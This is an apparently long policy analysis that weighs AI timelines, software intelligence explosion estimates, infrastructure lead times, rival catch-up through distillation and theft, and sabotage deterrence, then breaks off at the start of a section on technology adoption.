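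The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

They wanted to predict an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April Kokotajlo thought this would take an 80 percent time horizon of one year, down from his earlier estimate of three. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80 percent horizon of four hours on METR's chart. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings. The automated coder then arrives in early 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in mid-2031 if each takes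 seven. Requiring a three-year horizon would add about six months at the faster pace and eleven months at the slower one. Kokotajlo's median forecast in April was mid-2028, which implies that the doublings speed up.

So the result depends heavily on choices the data don't settle. By August the AI Futures Project was calling it a huge weakness that nobody knew what horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did.

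METR's tests have also become too easy for the newest models. In May 2026 METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few longest ones, so a handful of successes or failures can change it greatly. Longer tasks would help, but METR would need people to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes them.

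The AI Futures Project responded by adding two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The simple version of the second method assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder. The speedup minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, from August 2026 to around May 2028. With a present speedup of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. All three methods produced similar dates, though the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

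Naam argues that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own staff gave to AI. After Naam adjusted for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, Google's systems succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks that take about 16. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field may finish up to ten times as fast. But OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

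These figures are strong evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job a company can hand over to AI. They are less direct evidence against fast AI research, since researchers who must check their AI's work every few minutes may still get much more done.

### What can be ready in time

Governments can do some things quickly, but anything that involves building takes longer. A license rule takes effect on its stated date, and Grunewald estimates that controls on finished chips affect Chinese models within about two years.

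- **Data centers.** xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. Epoch AI, which tracks such projects, estimated in 2025 that the first sites to draw a gigawatt of power would take between one and four years from the start of construction.
- **Chip factories.** The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years later.
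- **Power plants.** Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in its 2024 *Queued Up* report that a typical American project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to operating.
- **Technical standards.** The International Organization for Standardization says that developing a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.
- **Workforce training.** The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives four or five years for an electrician's apprenticeship, and data centers and power plants both need electricians.
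- **Export consortia.** The July 2025 executive order on AI exports gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up its program, and companies 90 days to answer the call for proposals. After that a consortium still has to find customers, arrange finance and usually build data centers, so a total of two years would be quick.

If all of these began in January 2027, the standard would be ready around the start of 2030, the chip factory in mid-2031 and the power plant around the end of 2031. All would come too late if a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 or OpenAI meets its target of March 2028. They would all be ready before October 2032, the Metaculus date for general AI, but the power plant would be finished less than a year before it. If the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are right, they would all be in use for well over a decade beforehand.

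These lead times support Manheim's point about chip factories and power plants, and they count against slow frontier projects as much as slow export projects. A government that expects the decisive events in 2028 has to work with the chips and power it already has or can get quickly. Its remaining options are mostly export licenses, lab security and decisions about who gets existing compute.

### The payoff window

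The effect on an export program is easy to calculate. Assume that the program takes two years to deliver and then earns the same amount every year for ten years, and that the arrival of transformative AI ends the value of market share. If it arrives T years after the program starts, the program collects

years of earnings = T − 2, but never less than 0 or more than 10.

If the program takes two years to deliver, the government collects one year of earnings out of ten if transformative AI arrives in year three, and all ten if it arrives in year fifteen. A program that started in January 2027 would collect a little under four years of earnings by the Metaculus date of October 2032. If delivery took three years instead of two, the government would collect nothing in the year-three case but would still collect all ten years in the year-fifteen case.

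Uncertainty about the arrival date also lowers the program's expected value. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in year three or year fifteen, the program collects an average of (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 years of earnings. An official who used only the average arrival date, year nine, would expect seven. That estimate is too high because a very late arrival can't raise the total above ten years of earnings, while an early one can remove nearly all of them.

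If the program costs as much as it earns in four years, it still breaks even on average when the early date has a two-thirds chance. To judge whether it is the best use of the money, the government also has to compare it with what spending on the frontier would yield, as in the break-even formula.

The example's harshest assumption is that market share becomes worthless overnight. Supporters of exports can reply that much of what a program builds would remain useful. A data center in a partner country can run a better model when one appears, and customers who already have contracts, trained staff and software built around an American system may be the first to buy its successor. Early revenue can pay for frontier research before transformative AI arrives. A government that has spent years supplying AI to its allies may also find it easier to agree with them on rules for using transformative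 AI.

If each later year keeps half its value, the program collects 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 years of earnings in the year-three case instead of one, and the forecast matters much less. The date would not matter if those years kept their full value.

Half may be too high for some of these assets. Chips age, and a data center that can run a newer American model can usually run a Chinese one too. Customers may also leave a familiar supplier if the alternative is far more capable, and an AI able to do most office work might rewrite their software cheaply enough to make switching easy. Revenue already spent on research is safer, because a later collapse in market share wouldn't undo that research.

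The lasting value of market share also depends on takeoff speed. If AI improves gradually after it becomes transformative, existing customers have time to upgrade, and their supplier can keep many of them. If one country gains a decisive strategic advantage within months, its earlier market share will add little to its power, and its rivals' market share will do little to protect them.

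## Whether a small lead grows or fades once AI speeds up AI research

The best-known way for a lead of a few months to grow into a decisive strategic advantage is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms and progress accelerates without more chips.

### The feedback loop

The loop begins when AI systems take over research that people now do. They find better algorithms, which let the same chips train a better model or run more copies of an existing one. These better or more numerous AI researchers then find the next improvements sooner. The loop doesn't have to wait for new chip factories, and a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately.

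AI could supply an enormous research workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's working day corresponds to 500,000 tokens, that equals the daily work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

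But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. So the time it takes changes by this factor:

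time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table starts with better software doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, which is the estimate of the current rate that Chan and colleagues use.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
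|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 months | 15 months | 65 months |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.5 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 4.5 months | 1.2 months | 1 week |

No acceleration of this kind can last forever, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals were wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1.

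Chan and colleagues average these central estimates and find that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months of full automation if nothing else slowed it. This result depends both on r and on how much extra researchers speed up progress. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, since they also warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers made progress only 1.4 times as fast and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years and eight months.

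Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that feedback from AI systems doing AI research would probably overcome diminishing returns. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden then modeled how far the process might go. They let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, assumed that full automation would initially speed up software progress 2 to 32 times, and put the physical limits 6 to 16 factors of ten above present efficiency. They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

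Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into one. These probabilities depend on ranges the two chose by judgment. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the Chan paper, which has 22 authors, so its agreement with Forethought's work is not independent confirmation.

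Another weakness of the historical data is that software may get credit for progress that also needed more chips, in which case r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Researchers were getting many more chips during the years that these estimates cover, and some algorithms help much more at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer has a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it has little. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

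### Experiments, time and low-hanging fruit

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, according to one estimate of its spending. Millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. Chan and colleagues report that a software intelligence explosion appears impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they also reduce the compute needed to train the largest models. Small experiments may be enough if researchers learn to predict from them what will work at large scale, but nobody outside the labs has enough data to know whether this is possible.

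Time is another constraint, since a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that progress can grow without bound in a finite time only if the time for each round of the loop approaches zero. Even very large improvements cannot produce that result if every round takes at least, say, a month. But such improvements can still produce faster-than-exponential growth, which would be enough to upset the balance between two countries.

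Tests may be even slower outside AI research. An AI can change a training program and measure the result within hours, while a new drug or material needs laboratory work. Work that AI cannot speed up also limits the whole process. If a tenth of the work continues at its old pace, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

Diminishing returns may also set in early for AI in particular. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the high ones. METR tested something similar using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.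 METR gave six AI models a recent version of the program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and they made only small contributions. This is evidence against runaway progress with those models, but the program was already highly optimized and newer models may do better.

### How strong the loop is now

The value of r describes what would happen after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the loop is today. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Training a model that scores one point higher currently takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, which the paper estimates takes about 15 percent more research effort. So the loop can accelerate by itself only if each extra point makes AI useful enough to add at least 15 percent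 to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9 percent at most. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that gain works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If AI only doubled their productivity, each point added about 4 percent.

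The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, but the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

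Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in broad ones. AI might quickly become better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, while its judgment in messier work improves slowly. Some accelerations could also be short, and a lead that came from one would stop growing when it ended. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

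### What the labs report about their own research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's research work AI leads under high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code in May, but this is also a poor measure of speed because writing code is only part of the job.

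In September 2026, Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. METR later estimated the acceleration at just under twofold, or about 1.7 times counting only AI's contribution. The best outside evidence therefore suggests that AI already speeds up research a good deal at one company, but it does not show that the speedup is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's chips and staff were also growing.

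OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks that took the AI four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

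OpenAI's researchers now use AI much more. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's report that Willison (2026) reproduces. But spending can rise much faster than the number of useful discoveries. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat. This is a useful check on the labs' claims, though a system that fails as often as before may still save time if people now give it harder work or run many copies at once.

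### What a speed-up does to a four-month lead

Suppose two countries are four months apart, and AI makes research k times as fast once a country's systems reach a certain level. The leader gets there first. The follower needs another four months at the ordinary pace, and by then the gap between them is:

gap = 4 × k months of ordinary progress

If k is 2, a 4-month gap grows to 8 months. If k is 10, it grows to 40 months, about the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the summer of 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a k of about 1.7, which would make the gap just under 7 months. The staff's fourfold estimate would be the wrong value for k, which measures how fast AI improves rather than how productive engineers feel.

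The follower is still only four months behind on the calendar. If it gets the same speed-up at the same capability level, it will reach every later level four months after the leader. The capability gap keeps widening if r is above 1, because progress keeps accelerating, and shrinks again if r is below 1, because progress slows. Either way, the leader has a four-month head start in which to use its advantage.

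If both countries speed up at the same time, the lead shrinks in calendar time instead. The gap stays at four months of ordinary progress, but the follower can cover it in two months if k is 2 and in 12 days if k is 10. Both might speed up together if the leader sold access to its best AI researcher, if someone released an equally good open-weight model, or if several labs made the same discoveries at about the same time.

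Partial access can remove most of the advantage. If the follower's research goes j times as fast during the four months, the gap at the end is:

gap = 4 + 4 × (k − j) months of ordinary progress

With a k of 10, a follower whose research goes eight times as fast ends up 12 months behind instead of 40. It might get that speed-up by copying the leader's methods or by using a slightly older model. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers makes copying harder, since outsiders cannot collect the model's answers, but it gives up the revenue from selling the model.

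Theft shrinks a lead most suddenly, because a spy who steals the leader's newest model closes most of the gap in a day. But the thief still needs chips, and a country with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only about a fifth as many AI researchers. The leader would then start to pull ahead again unless the thief kept stealing. A government that relies on a fast takeoff therefore needs both lab security to prevent theft and chip controls to limit how many AI researchers a rival can run.

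### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Even a 40-month gap in AI capability does not by itself give the leader power over a rival. *Situational Awareness*' chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that an AI research explosion will spread to robotics and other sciences within years, and that superintelligence would likely provide a decisive military advantage. To gain that advantage during a four-month head start, the leader would have to invent new weapons or methods, produce them, supply them to its forces and use them, all before the follower reached the same level of AI capability.

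The leader can most easily exploit its lead through cyberattacks, which need little besides software and access to the target. Chan and colleagues use them as their example of how a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But they also note that experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials may keep even superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technology. A new missile defense, for example, needs sensors, interceptors and factories. If those take two years to build, a four-month lead is too short, however good the design is.

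Nuclear weapons make the test harder. A country that wants to overcome a nuclear-armed rival has to prevent retaliation by finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, disabling the systems that control them, or intercepting the missiles. Suppose 100 warheads survive a first strike and the defense has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all of them is only 37 percent. If the chance for each warhead is 95 percent, the chance of stopping all of them falls below 1 percent. AI could improve every part of such an attack, but the leading country would have to risk its own cities on untried systems.

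Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to doubt that a few months' lead in AI would let the United States or China defeat the other, but it gives less protection against smaller losses. A country with much better AI could take over markets, steal secrets or damage a rival's networks without giving the rival enough reason to launch a nuclear attack. It could also have a decisive advantage over countries that have no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on their behalf.

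If the leading country were two years ahead instead of four months, it could build factories and test defenses before its rival caught up. The case for racing for the frontier is therefore stronger if a government can widen its lead before takeoff than if it has to rely on AI to widen it afterwards.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if these failed, attack power plants or the data centers themselves. Each state would know this, so none would gain by making an open bid for dominance.

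The rival has to do less for this argument to hold than for nuclear deterrence to work. Data centers are large, depend on outside power and are much easier to hit than submarines. A rival that expects to lose everything also has a strong motive to act early, and Chan and colleagues agree that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke preemptive action.

But the rival has to know when to act. A software intelligence explosion needs no new buildings, and most of the evidence for it would be inside one company. If a year's progress takes five weeks, more than a year's progress will happen while a government spends two months confirming a report and agreeing on a response. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Research automation has no obvious point at which it becomes a bid for dominance, so one government might see a threat to its survival in work that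 another considers routine.

Sabotage might also fail. Cyberattacks may only delay a project, and the leader can spread its work over many sites or keep copies of its models elsewhere. Bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so the leader may doubt that its rival would do it. The threat of sabotage is least believable when a lead is growing fastest, because rivals may have too little time to observe the takeoff.

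The threat of sabotage lowers the expected benefit of racing, as copying does. It also makes secrecy risky, because a rival that cannot see what a project is doing may assume the worst. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries make clear in advance whether and how they would respond to a rapid scale-up of automated AI research, share incident reports, and work on ways to verify agreements. Most countries could not carry out this kind of sabotage against the United States or China, so they cannot count on it to protect them if they neglect the frontier.

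## How fast rivals catch up and what that does to a lead

A rival that is losing ground doesn't have to sabotage the leader if it can catch up. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and he asks how a developer with a tenth of the compute can stay close to the frontier.

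### Routes to the frontier

The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to read what others publish. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped publishing many of their model designs, but that people could still pick up the ideas at the right parties in San Francisco.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but people and ideas move in both directions, which limits how much this helps followers. The leading labs read their followers' papers, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does.

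Followers also make their own discoveries, and knowing that something is possible helps them. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

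Distillation favors followers more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also requires little data. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times.

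Ho roughly estimates that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its compute, but probably not ten times. Small models can learn only part of what a large one can do. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, while models distilled from it scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters and only 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. To reason well across many kinds of task, a follower's model also has to learn by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute.

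A thief can skip training by copying the finished model. Training may occupy tens of thousands of chips, but the model is a file of gigabytes or terabytes.

### What chip controls can slow

Chip controls can't stop a follower from reading a paper, hiring a researcher or stealing a file, but they limit what it can do next, because it still needs chips to run its own experiments, train a new model with someone else's method or run a stolen model. Controls do less against distillation, because it saves compute. The leader can do more to prevent distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model off the market.

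A simple calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and distillation makes that compute go four times as far. The follower is then short by a factor of 10/4 = 2.5, and the time it needs to match today's leading model is:

years = log(2.5) / log(yearly growth factor of compute × efficiency)

If better algorithms triple efficiency every year and the follower also triples its compute, the growth factor is 9 and the follower needs 5 months to catch up. If chip controls freeze its compute, the factor is 3 and it needs 10 months. Blocking distillation instead of freezing compute would raise the time from 5 months to about 13, and doing both would raise it to about 25. The inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest that action against distillation could matter as much as tighter chip controls. The effect of a freeze would also grow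 over time, because the leader would keep adding chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers reportedly route them through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and DeepSeek built competitive models through better memory management and synthetic data. Smuggling is a serious weakness in the controls, but the efficiency argument is less convincing. American labs can adopt the same improvements, and a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides become equally efficient. According to Heim, DeepSeek had also reportedly acquired 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States tightened its controls, so its early success is poor evidence that the controls fail.

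Ho doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. After that he is much less sure, because China may produce more of its own chips.

### How long the lag is

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test an open-weight model and many of the best are Chinese. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out on April 20. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, so Kimi was five months behind at release by the stricter count.

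The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) focuses on hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI published its findings in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and a May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures.

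| Source and date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, broad index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, broad index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter count |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
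| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch's measure of the broad lag grew slightly, while AISI's measure of the lag in hacking fell from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025. Epoch's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two use different tests.

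Individual models lose the top position much faster than that. GPT-4 led Epoch's index the longest, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By Epoch AI's published scores, six models held first place for an average of 43 days each between August 7, 2025 and April 23, 2026. GPT-5 led for 103 days, while GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks each. Many of the differences in score were smaller than the margins of error. All six models came from OpenAI or Google, so the quick turnover is evidence of close competition between American labs rather than of China catching up.

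### What the same ability costs

Followers usually sell the same ability for less. AISI found that 100 million tokens of simulated hacking cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price per completed task is more useful to a buyer, since some models need more tokens than others. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

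That advantage nearly disappears against GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. So a follower can greatly undercut a flagship model without undercutting every model from the leader's country.

Failures also change the cost comparison. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $10 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If checking each attempt takes $20 of a person's time, a completed task costs (1 + 20) / 0.5 = $42 with the cheap model and (10 + 20) / 0.9 = about $33 with the expensive one. If checking is free, a completed task costs $2 with the cheap model and about $11 with the expensive one. AISI's figures omit this effect because they cover only tasks that neither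 model failed.

### Why the public gap may be too small

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers while costing 40 percent less. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in joint testing by AISI and CAISI, Kimi was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

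The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense if American safeguards withhold the most dangerous answers from anyone trying to collect them.

Easy tests hide differences of this kind. On one mathematics test in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

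A follower can also tune its models for well-known tests, which can make the lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and considers this kind of tuning a plausible reason. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them, which would make the lead look larger than it is.

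The largest source of uncertainty is models that outsiders cannot use. Epoch leaves out models without enough public test results, and leading labs don't always release their strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. For some time, Anthropic gave very few people access to Mythos. AISI warns that its July finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

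A lag in months also measures only how long followers took to match an earlier model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Nobody can know how long followers will take to close that gap until they do.

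If the true lag is closer to a year, that would be good news for a frontier-first government, but a year is still short for some purposes. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, put China eight months behind in June 2026. He argued that even if China were 15 months behind, it would soon have a model as capable as Mythos. The same number of months would also matter more in a fast takeoff.

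### What commoditization does to each strategy

Commoditization happens when models become interchangeable and cheap, so that owning the best one earns little. It threatens the frontier-first strategy by shortening the time a lab has to recover its costs. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion developing a model and earns $1 billion a month from it until a cheap equivalent appears, and nothing afterwards. The lab makes $2 billion if its lead lasts eight months, but loses $2 billion if it lasts four. If leads were that short, private investors would stop funding frontier models, and a government that wanted to keep the lead would have to pay for it.

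A follower with lower research costs can sell at a price the leader can't match. Ho calls research costs the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so copying even part of the leader's research saves a follower considerable money.

Commoditization both helps and hurts an adoption-first government. Cheap models help its own firms use AI, and they support the view that using AI matters more than having the best system. But its suppliers have to win customers through price, distribution and trust, where a fast follower may do better. A foreign ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps its data at home, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the model. Customers of American companies have less certainty that a model will stay available. Mallaby recounts that Washington let Anthropic release Mythos more widely in 2026 and then told the company to pull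 it.

So far, most of the money has gone to the leaders. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had risen sharply to more than $65 billion by August 2026. Z.ai's revenue in all of 2025 was $105 million. If that doubled again in 2026, as it had every year since 2022, Anthropic's would still be about 300 times as large. Revenue understates how much Z.ai's models are used, since anyone can run them without paying the company, but a gap this large would be unlikely if customers already saw all good models as interchangeable.

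Nathan Lambert's explanation in Interconnects is that once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost of that task falls dramatically, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people pay for those. The price example above fits this explanation, because a small difference in reliability can be worth much more than a large difference in token prices.

Anthropic's revenue is weaker evidence about what happens next. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The two newer models had been out for only weeks when they wrote, too little time for most large customers to switch. High revenue can also come with thin profits. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable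 quarter, and he expects competition from open models to hold down prices and margins.

If Lambert is right, private funding for frontier models will continue as long as each new model can do valuable work that cheaper ones can't. If progress at the frontier slowed, followers would have time to build models that can do the most profitable tasks, and the leaders could lose much of their income just as their research became less productive.

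## How slowly AI spreads through an economy, and the case for adoption first

If a rival's models are only months behind, the country that gains most from AI may be the one that uses it most. Jeffrey Ding, who disputes Anthropic's short timelines, developed this argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He says countries become dominant by spreading certain technologies throughout their economies, and that who invents them matters much less.

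### Ding's theory of national power

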